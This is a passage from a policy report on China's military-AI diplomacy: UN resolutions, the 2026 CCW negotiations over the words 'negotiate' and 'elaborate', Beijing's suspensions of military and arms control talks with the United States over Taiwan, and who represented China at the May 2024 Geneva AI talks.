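The General Assembly is more useful to China as an audience, since most of its members are developing countries and many share China's dislike of technology restrictions. China has let other countries write the resolutions on military AI, but it sponsors its own resolution on the peaceful uses of technology. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says this resolution affirms that measures against nuclear, chemical and biological weapons should not hamper peaceful cooperation, and links it to a fairer, "non-discriminatory" system of export controls.

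The Assembly passed the resolution again in December 2026, by what CGTN called an overwhelming majority, and China's foreign ministry used the result to condemn technology barriers. The ministry also told the First Committee that China had held an event during the Assembly's 2024 session on helping developing countries build AI capacity.

A UN text also appeals to Beijing because it is more separate from American alliances. If a UN document and the American declaration on military AI contained the same sentence on testing, China could endorse it in the UN document without appearing to join a group that Washington had assembled. This would matter most to officials who see the declaration as part of a policy of containment.

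### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

On 5 September 2026, nearly 130 countries at the CCW talks agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, a first step towards talks on a possible treaty, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The CCW works by consensus, so any party could have blocked the text, and China must at least have let it through. The text mattered for China's position because its diplomats had made agreement on definitions one of their conditions for a treaty.

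The CCW's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Most states wanted to start negotiating a legally binding protocol and finish it by 2028. The dispute was over whether to negotiate a protocol, which states would expect to adopt as a treaty, or keep the November 2023 mandate's wording, to "consider and formulate" elements, which might never become one. Human Rights Watch (2024) quoted that wording when it accused a few major military powers of exploiting the consensus rule to block negotiations.

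Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, followed the wording through the final days:

| Stage of the talks | What states would do | What they would produce |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate of November 2023 | "Consider and formulate" | Elements of an instrument of unspecified nature |
| Early in the 2026 conference | "Negotiate" | A legally binding protocol |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate" | A protocol, or an "instrument or instruments" |
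| Friday afternoon | Negotiate | A "framework protocol", a term that hardly anyone seemed to understand |
| Saturday, about 2 a.m. | "Negotiate, by consensus" | An instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 a.m. | "Elaborate, by consensus" | An instrument |

Between Friday afternoon and 2 a.m., the majority had also offered an instrument with both binding and non-binding parts. Russia still refused to accept the word "negotiate". Its head of delegation reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow to agree to negotiations of any kind. By 3:30 a.m. the majority had dropped both that word and the reference to prohibitions.

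The expert group will continue drafting until 2028 and will recommend whether the text should be legally binding, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). Any party can dispute the text's legal status again in 2028.

Løvold blames Russia and the United States and does not mention China. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) likewise attributes the weak result to opposition from big arms producers such as those two. China may have been willing to accept "negotiate", since the September text had moved towards meeting its stated conditions, or it may have welcomed the word's removal. Because Russia refused, China never had to reveal its position.

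The consensus rule benefits China even when China does not use its own veto. As long as Russia or the United States objects to a treaty, China can say that it supports one in principle without having to prove it. The November result is therefore poor evidence of whether China is obstructing the talks or wants them to succeed.

### The June 2026 exchanges on military AI

The meeting that China had voted for took place in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026. It was the first UN gathering devoted to military AI in general. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that the United States did not attend. Fudan University reported that Shen Jian addressed the meeting for China.

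Participants discussed American targeting software used against Iran earlier that year and systems that recommend courses of action to commanders. Many warned that faster decisions leave less time for human judgement and that errors could escalate a conflict. Proposals included a binding ban on AI in targeting, exchanges of information, and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. Participants reached no consensus on any of these, and Russia firmly opposed binding measures. Klare attributes none of the proposals to China.

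China's attendance is weak evidence of interest in safety work, because the Assembly had asked only for a discussion and a factual summary. The American absence mattered more for cooperation between the two countries, because it meant Chinese and American officials could not discuss anything there.

### Whether the preference helps work with Washington

The schedule of the June meeting supports the critics who say that large forums cannot handle test methods. The UN budgeted for 18 hours, in two three-hour sessions a day over three days. If the member states had divided that time equally, each would have had less than six minutes, with nothing left for the Red Cross, universities and companies that could also attend.

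To compare how they check that a drone obeys a stop command while an enemy jams its radio, Chinese and American engineers would have to describe the jamming, the number of trials and the failure rate they accept. Neither side would do that in front of India, Russia and more than a hundred other governments, however much time they were given. A UN forum is much better suited to definitions and declared principles, and the September text suggests that it can sometimes produce them.

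The accusation of delay is harder to judge, but the public evidence shows more clearly that China tolerates delay than that it causes it. China praises a deadlocked disarmament conference, insists that the CCW is the right place for autonomous weapons, and has abstained whenever the Assembly tried to speed up the CCW's work. A government that wanted to slow things down would do the same. But China also voted to hold the June exchanges, which the United States voted against, and it was Russia that removed "negotiate" in November.

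Defenders of the UN route reasonably argue that it makes talks with the United States on military AI easier for Chinese diplomats to propose. A diplomat who proposes such talks may have to convince superiors that he is not yielding to American pressure, which is easier if he can cite a resolution that China and 166 other states supported. He could present a bilateral meeting as a follow-up to the General Assembly's work and use phrases that the PLA's representatives have already had a chance to object to.

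The argument was stronger when Washington supported the same texts. In November 2025 the American delegate told the First Committee that his government would reject "any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". An American official can hardly answer a Chinese proposal by citing a resolution his own government opposed. The resolutions now give political cover to only Chinese officials, and a Chinese reference to the UN could even make a proposal less welcome in Washington.

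In the same statement, the American delegate said that the United States welcomed engagement on military AI "outside the UN", which offers a way around this problem. China's preference does not rule that out, since Xi has discussed AI directly with both Biden and Trump. The preference would become an obstacle if Beijing insisted on settling principles at the UN before its officers discussed anything practical with Americans, but none of its votes commits it to doing so.

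China can also attend UN meetings without seeming to do Washington a favour. It took part in the Assembly's vote on autonomous weapons in December 2024, for example, although it had halted arms control talks with the United States that July. Because China uses bilateral talks as leverage, the UN may be the easier place to keep diplomats talking about military AI during a dispute. However, these diplomats are not the officials who would have to explain a drone malfunction.

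## Suspending military and arms control talks over Taiwan, 2022 and 2024

Chinese and American officers meet through only a few regular channels, and Beijing can close them at short notice. It cancelled three military dialogues in August 2022 and halted arms control talks in July 2024, both times blaming American conduct over Taiwan, the self-governing island that China claims. Neither dispute concerned AI, but an exchange on testing military AI would probably depend on the same channels and many of the same people.

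### The cancellations of August 2022

Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in early August 2022. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs responded on 5 August by announcing eight measures (*The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures*, 2022). China cancelled three military dialogues and suspended cooperation on climate change, drug control, transnational crime, legal assistance and the return of illegal migrants.

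The South China Morning Post's *What defence dialogues did Beijing cancel after Pelosi's Taiwan trip* explained the purpose of the dialogues and reported that China had never called off the policy talks before, although the maritime meetings had fallen through more than once. The Pentagon (2024) and U.S. Indo-Pacific Command (2024) later gave dates for the meetings before and after the suspension.

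| Channel | Purpose | Last meeting before the break | Restart | Time from cancellation to restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theatre commanders' talks | Contact between the commanders whose forces meet in the South and East China Seas | Unclear | Leaders agreed in November 2023 to resume calls | At least 15 months |
| Defense Policy Coordination Talks | Annual meeting of the two defence departments since 2005, recently focused on managing crises | September 2021 | 8–9 January 2024 | 17 months |
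| Meetings under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998 | Annual discussion of safety and encounters at sea | December 2021 | 3–4 April 2024 | 20 months |

Since the previous meetings took place well before Pelosi's visit, the two militaries went more than two years without either of the annual ones. Several other contacts survived, at least formally:

- Biden and Xi still met, as did their senior advisers.
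- The direct lines between defence ministers and between chiefs of staff still existed, though the Chinese side did not answer them in the week of the visit.
- The defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, met the Chinese minister Wei Fenghe in November 2022. In June 2023 he only shook hands with Wei's successor, Li Shangfu, according to George Washington University.
- Working-level contact continued fairly routinely, as a speaker at an Atlantic Council event on the Pentagon's China report acknowledged.
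- The 2014 agreements on announcing major military activities and on conduct at sea and in the air remained in place.

After US forces shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China refused a call from US Defence Secretary Lloyd Austin, as Freeman and McFarland recount in *Seatbelts for Speeders* (2026). American officials had understood that the two countries created their defence telephone link for exactly this kind of event.

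The Chinese and US governments described the same period differently. In August 2023 the Chinese defence ministry said that military communication "has not stopped", according to South China Morning Post's *China spells out ‘obstacles’ to resuming high-level military talks with the US*, and confirmed that China had joined a US-hosted meeting of defence chiefs in Fiji. The Pentagon wrote in its *Fact Sheet* (2023) that the PLA had largely denied, cancelled or ignored contacts since the start of 2022. Both accounts can be true, because the Pentagon was counting the engagements it had asked for, while the ministry counted only those that still took place.

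China was hardly using the theatre commanders' channel even before it cancelled those talks. Admiral John Aquilino, who commanded US forces in the Pacific, said in 2023 that he had been asking for about two and a half years to speak to two Chinese theatre commanders and that neither had ever accepted, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported.

Biden and Xi agreed to restore the channels when they met in Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023) lists the policy talks, the maritime meetings and calls between theatre commanders. It also includes an agreement that the two governments would discuss AI.

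Military talks took months to restart. Beran, a White House official, told reporters that the militaries had needed "a signal from the very top", and that Austin still had nobody to call because China had no defence minister (Breaking Defense, *Still ways to go before mil to mil talks with China restart*, 2023). General Charles Brown, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, spoke by video to his Chinese counterpart, Liu Zhenli, on 21 December (Kuramitsu, *China, U.S. Restore Military Communications*, 2024). Austin spoke to the new minister, Dong Jun, the following April (Robertson, *Austin speaks with Chinese counterpart in latest reopening of talks*, 2024).

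### The halt of July 2024

China halted the arms control consultations after one meeting, held in Washington on 6 November 2023. Those were the first such talks in nearly five years. Mallory Stewart, who led the American side, later said that she had seen little substantive progress and that it was unrealistic to expect any from a first meeting.

The United States wanted a second round of arms control talks. On 17 July 2024, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Lin Jian announced that China would "hold off" discussing one because American arms sales to Taiwan had damaged the political atmosphere. He said that for talks to resume, Washington must respect China's core interests and "create necessary conditions" for dialogue (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2024*, 2024). The State Department replied that China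 was undermining strategic stability, according to *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales* (Liang, 2024).

Beijing was more selective in 2024 than in 2022, halting a channel run by diplomats but keeping the military ones. ABC News' *US-China military leaders hold routine talks to discuss South China Sea tensions* reported that defence officials from both countries held their policy talks in Beijing that September. Chinese Defence Minister Dong Jun declined to meet US Defence Secretary Lloyd Austin in November, but the September talks show that a dispute over Taiwan does not always stop the two militaries from meeting.

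It is unclear whether the arms control consultations have resumed. If they have not, this break has lasted over two years, longer than any of the three that followed Pelosi's visit. Analysts in Global Times' *US 'shifts blame' after damaging political atmosphere for arms control talks* (2024) said such talks can cover AI, so the break might also have stopped a discussion of military AI.

### The leverage argument

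Many Americans suspect that China suspends these talks to gain leverage. The reasoning goes as follows:

1. American officials fear that an accident at sea or in the air could start a war.
2. They therefore want military and arms control talks even when relations are bad.
3. Chinese leaders worry less about accidents, and may think that uncertainty makes US forces more cautious.
4. A cancelled meeting therefore costs Washington more than it costs Beijing.
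5. To get the meeting back, Washington may give up something that Beijing dislikes, such as an arms sale.

There is good evidence that the United States was eager for talks. The Stimson Center noted that arms control and crisis management were among the few areas where US officials seemed keen on diplomacy with China. In May 2023, a senior US defence official said that China had declined or ignored more than a dozen requests for meetings of senior leaders since 2021, as well as nearly ten working-level engagements, according to Space War.

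Chinese indifference to the risk of escalation is harder to establish. Kurt Campbell, a former US deputy secretary of state, argues in *The U.S.-China Crisis Waiting to Happen* (Foreign Affairs, 2025) that Beijing does not appear worried about this risk and may even see it as useful. But in autumn 2020 Beijing wrongly suspected that the United States was planning to attack Chinese outposts in the South China Sea, according to Crisis Group's *Risky Competition* (2022). General Mark Milley's Chinese counterpart took a call from Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, who told him that no attack was coming.

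China therefore seems to value a direct line when it thinks it might be attacked. This matters for AI because a malfunctioning American drone could look like the start of an attack. Beijing might then want an explanation as much as Washington wanted to give one.

China's defence ministry called the 2022 measures a "necessary warning" (Jiang 2022, *China's Defense Ministry defends cancellation of military talks*), and Chinese officials do not describe the suspensions as leverage. *Halt of Sino-US military talks shows country's resolve to safeguard core interest* (Jiang 2022), also published in China Daily, quotes observers who acknowledged that cancelling the talks raised the risk of conflict but thought it showed resolve. On this view, the danger helps make the warning convincing, and Beijing may not expect a concession in return.

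### Why Chinese officials tie safety talks to politics

Lin's complaint about the political atmosphere reflects a consistent Chinese position. Freeman and McFarland write that Beijing sees crisis hotlines as a distraction from the root cause of instability, which it believes is Washington's refusal to accept China's political system and respect its core interests. This view has some merit, since a war over Taiwan is more likely to result from a political decision than from an unanswered hotline call.

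The United States has also cut contacts for political reasons. It suspended military exchanges in 1989 after the Tiananmen Square crackdown, and the first Trump administration abandoned a high-level security dialogue in 2019, according to *Why the U.S. and Chinese Militaries Aren't Talking Much Anymore* (Haenle, 2021). But a government can believe that the political dispute matters most and still want a working phone line, so that belief does not explain why China stops answering calls.

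A more specific objection is that safety measures encourage the United States to take risks. On this view, Freeman and McFarland write, the measures are like giving seatbelts to people who drive too fast. For example, if the two militaries have rules for encounters and a reliable hotline, a near miss during a US reconnaissance flight near Hainan, the Chinese island with a large military base, is less likely to become a crisis. An American commander can then approve more flights. China wants fewer flights, so from its point of view the hotline has made things worse. Some Chinese scholars told Haenle that they also saw operational dialogues as an unwelcome endorsement of US operations.

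The same reasoning would apply to AI testing, perhaps more strongly. Better tests would make uncrewed American boats and aircraft less likely to collide with Chinese ones, and the Pentagon could then send more of them near China's coast. A Chinese officer who reasons this way would not want to help improve the tests.

The break of 2022 and 2023 is a rough test of this objection, because China had closed several safety channels. American forces kept operating near China anyway. Campbell describes a Chinese warship cutting across the bow of a US destroyer in the Taiwan Strait at 150 yards in June 2023, and a Chinese fighter flying within ten feet of an American B-52 bomber that October. Help with safety might therefore affect the number of US patrols less than the objection implies, although two incidents cannot show whether the total number of operations rose or fell.

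Chinese authors also argue that openness favours the stronger military. Lu (2012) called transparency a tool that stronger countries use to contain weaker opponents. Mastro, who analysed more than 100 authoritative Chinese sources, found the related argument that transparency gives the opponent an operational advantage. Displaying weapons can help a strong military deter others but may reveal what a weaker one lacks. In 2024, an unnamed Chinese expert applied this argument to arms control, telling Global Times that Washington's real goal was to assess China's military build-up.

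Military weakness alone does not seem to explain China's reluctance to be transparent. Kardon (2010), in *China's Emerging Debate on Military Transparency*, saw signs that China was becoming more open as it grew stronger. Fifteen years later, Campbell considered the Chinese and US militaries comparable but still found the belief that transparency mainly helps Washington "stubbornly persistent" in the PLA. He thinks party leaders like ambiguity because it deters opponents and leaves them more choices in a crisis.

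For military AI, though, the older argument still works, because PLA engineers themselves think that China is behind.

### American arms sales and visits after each break

After the suspensions, the United States for the most part did not sell Taiwan fewer weapons or send fewer politicians there, which suggests that the suspensions gave China little leverage.

Senator Ed Markey led a congressional delegation to Taipei nine days after China cancelled the talks in 2022, and in September the Biden administration approved arms sales worth about $1.1 billion. In August 2023, while the talks were still suspended, the administration told Congress that it would give Taiwan $80 million in military financing. Liang notes that Taiwan had never received a weapons transfer under this programme, which is normally for sovereign states.

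Pelosi's successor, Kevin McCarthy, met Taiwan's president in California in April 2023 rather than in Taipei. This is the best evidence that Beijing's response changed American behaviour. But China also held large military exercises around Taiwan after Pelosi's visit, and these probably worried Washington and Taipei far more than the loss of some annual meetings.

US arms sales to Taiwan continued after the channels reopened. The State Department approved $300 million of military electronics and support in December 2023, the month of the Brown–Liu call, and another $75 million in February 2024. In June it approved $300 million of aircraft parts and $360 million of drones and loitering munitions. China halted the arms control talks in July, but Washington approved about $2 billion more in October. In December 2025 the Trump administration announced an $11 billion package.

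The public record contains no case in which Washington clearly gave up an arms sale to Taiwan to recover a military dialogue, though sales might have been even larger without the suspensions.

China had more success in 2026, when it threatened to cancel Xi's planned meeting with Trump, who valued the meeting more than military and arms control talks. It told Washington in September that it would call off the meeting if the United States approved new arms for Taiwan first, according to The Straits Times' *China threatens to cancel summit if US approves new arms sales* (2026). The meeting went ahead, and a $14 billion package was still on hold at the end of the month, as ABC News' *Taiwan says US arms sales to island are unchanged* (2026) reported.

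The threat was probably not the only reason for the delay. Trump had already said in May, after visiting Beijing, that he was undecided about an arms package (Blanchard and Lee, 2026, *Taiwan says it has not been told by US of arms sales*). Still, a summit appears to give Beijing more bargaining power than a meeting of colonels does.

### Military contacts in 2025 and 2026

Dong met Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, in early November 2025. Hegseth announced afterwards that the two countries would set up military channels to "deconflict and de-escalate" problems. Freeman and McFarland called such announcements a ritual with little practical effect, since China often negotiates new channels after a crisis and then leaves them unused in the next one.

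The $11 billion package came about a month after that meeting. It was around 30 times as large as the drone sale that preceded the 2024 halt, yet the maritime officers still met at least twice in 2026. The size of a sale is evidently a poor predictor of whether China will suspend talks. An analyst quoted in South China Morning Post's *Xi Biden talks help restore US China defence dialogues* said that military talks reflect the state of the relationship more than they improve it. That may be a better explanation, since both presidents wanted the relationship to go well in 2026.

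China and the United States discussed better communication channels before Xi's visit in September, according to The Star's *China, US may unveil measures to boost military ties* (2026). The crisis communication working group met in November, and the Pentagon's account of the meeting mentions "additional channels" for managing crises but names none (Newsroom America, *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington*, 2026). The account calls the group annual, but this was only its fourth meeting since the two militaries created it in 2020.

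More senior contacts may follow. On 13 November, the Chinese defence ministry spokesman Chen Xi neither confirmed nor denied rumours that Hegseth and the US commander in the Pacific would visit China, but said that the two defence departments were coordinating "dialogues at different levels", according to Xinhua.

Purges have removed several Chinese officials whom Americans knew. Wei Fenghe, who met Austin in 2022, and Li Shangfu, who shook Austin's hand in 2023, have both received suspended death sentences, according to Beijing Bulletin's *China reduces its footprint at Shangri-La Dialogue* (2026). Liu Zhenli, who spoke to Brown in 2023, has also been purged. In May 2026, a professor from the PLA's National Defense University and a retired diplomat represented China at the Shangri-La Dialogue, a yearly defence forum in Singapore that Chinese ministers used to attend.

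The purges do not seem to have stopped lower-level meetings. Senior Colonel Wang Wei, deputy head of the bureau for the Americas and Oceania in the PLA's Office of International Military Cooperation, led the Chinese side at one in Washington in November. His post makes handling foreign contacts part of his job. But Freeman and McFarland write that junior officials who deal directly with a foreign government risk accusations of foreign influence, and the purge of so many senior officers is unlikely to have made them bolder.

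These contacts have not yet faced a serious test. The $14 billion arms package for Taiwan was on hold as the militaries prepared to meet, and the German Marshall Fund's *A Holdup of US Arms for Taiwan* was still discussing the delay in November. If Trump approves the package, China's reaction will show how durable the channels are.

### Where an AI exchange would be safest

IAPS recommends adapting existing defence channels for military AI, including the maritime meetings, the policy talks and the defence telephone link. The maritime meetings are the most natural choice because officers there already review encounters between ships and aircraft. In November 2026 they agreed on an agenda for 2027, Global Times reported, and adding uncrewed craft to a later one would be a modest change. But China cancelled the maritime meetings and the policy talks in 2022, and any AI exchange held within either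 would have stopped too.

China might still suspend the exchange if it were moved out of the military. The foreign ministry handled the talks that China halted in 2024, and in 2022 China also suspended talks on climate change. Contacts between the leaders and their advisers survived both disputes, as did unofficial dialogues. Freeman and McFarland recommend using channels that neither side is likely to suspend, including quiet, regular meetings between designated officials. The two countries held such meetings from the 1950s until Henry Kissinger's visit in 1971, although they did not recognize each other and President Eisenhower repeatedly threatened China with nuclear weapons.

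The risk of suspension also matters more for some exchanges than for others. If the PLA and the Pentagon swapped documents on how they test drones against jamming, a 20-month break would delay the next swap, but each side would keep what it had already learned. Those documents could reasonably go through a military channel, where the people who understand them are easier to reach.

Incident notification is different because it has to work during the dispute itself. When a Chinese ship seized an American underwater drone in 2016, its crew acknowledged American radio messages asking for the drone's return but then ignored them. Neither side seems to have used the defence telephone link.

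Freeman and McFarland support a text-based hotline that would let a junior official confirm receipt of a message without giving a formal reply. This might suit the Chinese system, in which officials avoid speaking to Americans until the top leaders have decided what to say. That decision can take days, but a captain has only minutes to respond when a drone turns towards his ship.

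## The Geneva talks of May 2024 and who represented China

Chinese and American officials held their first official meeting on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, a few months after their militaries had started talking again. Neither government listed anyone from its armed forces among the participants. The meeting produced no agreement, and the two governments did not hold another while Biden was president.

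### What the presidents agreed at Woodside

Biden and Xi agreed on the talks when they met at Woodside in November 2023. Biden told reporters afterwards that the two countries would "get our experts together" to discuss the risks and safety of AI. According to Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI ‘risk and safety’ talks with China*, this was the last of three points he announced, after military contacts and work against fentanyl. AI and the military were therefore separate items from the start.

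The presidents did not pledge at the summit to keep AI out of autonomous weapons and the control of nuclear warheads, although the South China Morning Post had reported beforehand that they would. They also did not set up formal talks on AI in nuclear command, according to a New York Times report quoted in Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon*. Biden's aides said that Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, would instead keep discussing the subject with Wang Yi. This left the military question that most interested Washington to two senior officials rather than the experts.

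American officials narrowed the agenda further on the Friday before the Geneva meeting. They told reporters that the talks would cover risk and safety, with an emphasis on "advanced systems", according to Nextgov's *US, China to meet on AI risks* (2024). They wanted no joint statement, ruled out technical collaboration and said that American technology restrictions were not up for negotiation. Breaking Defense's *US, China will meet in Geneva this week to discuss ‘AI Risk’* (2024) reported that the officials compared the talks to civilian efforts, such as the 2023 Bletchley Declaration on AI safety, and did not mention the American declaration on military AI. They also did not specify whether either country's defence department would attend.

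### The two delegations

After the talks, both governments published matching lists of the leaders and agencies involved. The American list appeared in the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024), and the Chinese list appeared in a foreign ministry readout that Geopolitechs translated.

| Role | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders | Yang Tao, head of the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania | Tarun Chhabra, senior director for technology and national security at the National Security Council (NSC); Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology |
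| Diplomacy | Ministry of Foreign Affairs | Department of State |
| Staff of the top leadership | Office of the party's Central Foreign Affairs Commission | White House, including the NSC |
| Economy and industry | National Development and Reform Commission; Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Department of Commerce |
| Science | Ministry of Science and Technology | None listed |
| Internet regulation | Cyberspace Administration of China | None listed |
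| Armed forces | None listed | None listed |

The Chinese list does not include the PLA, the defence ministry or the Central Military Commission, and the American list does not include the Pentagon. A Chinese officer is unlikely to have attended without being listed, because the Chinese foreign ministry named exactly the same Chinese bodies as the White House. It remains possible because the White House described the delegation as "including" those bodies. The PLA could also have helped write the delegation's instructions in Beijing, which a list of participants would not show.

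Yang, a director-general, ranks above the deputy directors-general who led China's delegations to the summits on responsible military AI in Seoul and A Coruña. But those two came from the foreign ministry's arms control department, which also negotiates on global AI governance. Geopolitechs argued in a commentary on the meeting that Beijing's choice of the North America department showed it saw the talks mainly as part of its relations with Washington, much like talks on climate change. The Americans, by contrast, sent technology specialists. Geopolitechs' interpretation seems right, although the lists name ministries but not departments, so Yang may have brought an arms control diplomat.

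### Two accounts of one meeting

| Subject | American readout | Chinese readout |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | "Candid and constructive" | In-depth, professional and constructive |
| Risk | The two sides compared their approaches to AI safety and risk management. | They discussed the risks of AI, and how it could help economic and social development. |
| Complaint | Misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" | American "restrictions and pressure" in the field of AI |
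| International rules | Countries should keep building a consensus on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. | The UN should play the leading role, and countries should agree on a framework and standards. |
| Further contact | Open lines of communication on AI risk are part of managing competition responsibly. | Both sides will carry out what the presidents agreed. |
| Military use | Nothing | Nothing |

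Chinese readers were told more than foreign readers about who attended the talks. The English summary on the Chinese government's website, CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), includes China's complaint about American restrictions but does not say who was in the Chinese delegation.

As well as raising complaints, China's delegates tried to reverse the tightening American limits on technology transfers and suggested joint research projects, according to China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024). American officials had publicly ruled out both four days earlier.

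It is harder to tell whether the delegates discussed military AI. The Americans probably raised it, at least as a grievance. Before the meeting, a senior US official complained that China was rapidly deploying AI in civilian, military and national security work, often in ways that undermined the security of the United States and its allies. According to CNBC Africa's *UPDATE 1-US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks*, the official said the talks would let Washington express such concerns directly. The word "misuse" in the American readout could refer to military AI, but according to Geopolitechs it more likely meant surveillance, disinformation and human rights.

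Nuclear weapons may also have come up. Before the talks, American officials would not say whether AI in nuclear command would be a priority. There is no public evidence that the delegations discussed how either military tests its AI, and no one listed in either delegation had the job of testing military AI.

### Why the talks stopped after one round

Both governments said they wanted to continue the talks. In June, Nathaniel Fick, the American ambassador for cyberspace, suggested the two sides could exchange information on how they align advanced AI with human values. When Sullivan visited Beijing in late August, he and Wang agreed to arrange a second round, according to the Chinese press release translated in Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue*. The Phnom Penh Post's *US, China agree to expand military talks, continue AI cooperation* reported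 that Beijing said only that the round would take place "at an appropriate time".

The two governments never held a second round, and neither appears to have explained why. Ryan Hass, a former American official who takes part in the Brookings dialogue with Tsinghua, blames poor preparation. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), he called the Geneva meeting "shambolic" and said that the two sides arrived with different expectations about the agenda and the outcome. The readouts support him. China wanted relief from export controls and the United States wanted to talk about risk, so Chinese officials may have seen little reason to come back.

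Time was also short, since the governments had needed six months to get from Woodside to Geneva and Biden had less than five months left in office after Sullivan's visit. The dispute over US arms sales to Taiwan is a weaker explanation, because China halted the arms control consultations over those sales in July 2024 but agreed to a second round of AI talks six weeks later.

The channel between Sullivan and Wang was already handling AI in nuclear command, which may have made a second round of talks less urgent. In *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, a report from Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, Camp and Bachman (2025) describe little direct follow-up to Geneva before the presidents' nuclear statement in November 2024.

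### What Yang Tao could have promised

If an American delegate had asked whether the PLA repeats all, some or none of its tests after engineers update the software on a patrol drone, Yang could have restated the official policy that people must keep control of weapons. But he would have had to ask the military for the testing procedure, and it could have declined to reply.

A promise to report accidents raises a similar problem. If the updated drone strayed towards an American ship, the unit flying it might know within minutes, but the foreign ministry would find out only when someone in the PLA told it. Diplomats therefore could not promise Washington a prompt warning unless the Central Military Commission had ordered the PLA to supply the information.

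Diplomats can still help with military AI by settling whether to hold a more technical meeting, and Beijing may well want that political agreement before it lets officers speak. Eventually, though, people other than diplomats have to take over the talks.

The American delegation had the same weakness to a lesser degree. Neither Chhabra nor Center ran weapons tests, but the NSC coordinates departments that include the Pentagon. The nearest Chinese equivalent in Geneva was the office of the party's Central Foreign Affairs Commission. Wang Yi directs both that office and the foreign ministry, but neither post gives him command of the PLA.

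### Talks with officers and talks without them

Diplomats also led the arms control consultations of November 2023. The United States proposed notifications of missile launches, a crisis hotline and measures to keep the two countries' activities in space from interfering with each other. The PLA would have had to carry out much of this. Bonnie Jenkins told a Senate committee on 15 May 2024, the day after the Geneva meeting, that China had given no substantive response and had declined a follow-on meeting (Liang and Kuramitsu 2024, *China Silent on U.S. Risk Reduction Proposals*).

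The maritime safety talks are more concrete, because the officers who attend them review particular encounters involving their own services. They can take a complaint about a manoeuvre back to the people responsible. At a similar meeting on AI, officers could ask why a particular drone had turned when it did.

Officers did not make those talks more durable, though, since China still cancelled them in 2022. The absence of officers also cannot fully explain the silence on missile launches, because China has a launch notification agreement with Russia and so can commit the PLA to such a measure when its leaders want to. Nuclear forces are also more sensitive than encounters at sea. The comparison suggests that officers make a discussion more specific, but it is weak evidence that they make Beijing more willing to agree.

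### Why China sent civilians

The party's control of the army only partly explains why no PLA officers attended the Geneva talks. The talks were between governments, and the PLA belongs to the party, so officers would have needed permission from the Central Military Commission to attend. That explains why officers do not attend by default, but not why the leaders chose not to send any, since the PLA was already in contact with Americans elsewhere. The military contacts agreed at Woodside had resumed months before the AI talks, as Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks* recounts. Dong Jun also met Lloyd Austin in Singapore on 31 May, 17 days after Geneva.

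Secrecy may also have influenced whom Beijing sent. Someone who knows how the PLA tests its systems also knows where they fail, and might reveal those weaknesses by accident or by refusing to answer a question. But Beijing could have sent an officer only to listen, and no public evidence shows that secrecy determined its choice.

The delegation fits much better with a wish to keep the agenda civilian. China sent officials responsible for industry, science and the economy, and it asked for technology and joint research. Sending a PLA officer could have hurt its case for buying more chips, because Washington justifies its chip controls partly by the military uses of AI. That would have been a sensible reason not to send one, though no Chinese official has given it.

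China may also have left out military officials because the American delegation included nobody from the Pentagon. The two delegations did not match agency by agency, since China's science ministry and internet regulator had no counterparts in the American delegation. But governments tend to care more about matching military representation, and Beijing would have had little reason to send a colonel to meet officials from the Commerce Department. It is unclear which government settled its list first.

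The civilian agenda and the makeup of the American delegation seem enough to explain who China sent. If so, the talks are only weak evidence that Beijing wants to keep the PLA out of discussions on AI. If Washington had offered to send Pentagon officials and asked for PLA officers in return, a Chinese refusal would be stronger evidence, but Washington is not known to have done so.

### Signs that the PLA has joined

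China evidently gives some thought to which officials it sends to AI talks. In July 2026, a source told Quartz (2026) that China would spend the next month deciding which ministries should join a new round of talks, and that it wanted technical discussions more than political ones. The two sides met that September during consultations on economic and trade issues, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). The new AI hotline may connect only officials who do not command military forces. *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety* (Prescott, 2026) suggests that it might amount to no more than phone calls between the US treasury secretary and a Chinese vice premier.

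The PLA could discuss AI with Americans even if it never joins these talks. Camp and Bachman recommended a separate official dialogue on military AI, and the existing military channels are another option. Evidence of PLA participation in such discussions could therefore appear in a defence ministry readout before it appears in a readout of the AI talks.

The defence ministry's name on a delegation list would be a fairly weak sign of Chinese receptivity, because the officers who handle foreign contacts might attend only to repeat the official line. It would mean more if China sent someone from a PLA test centre or the operations staff, because they could answer the question about the patrol drone. For accident notification, the best early evidence would be a named PLA duty office that replies to practice messages from the Pentagon, including at night and on public holidays.

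## The 2024 Biden–Xi statement on human control of nuclear decisions

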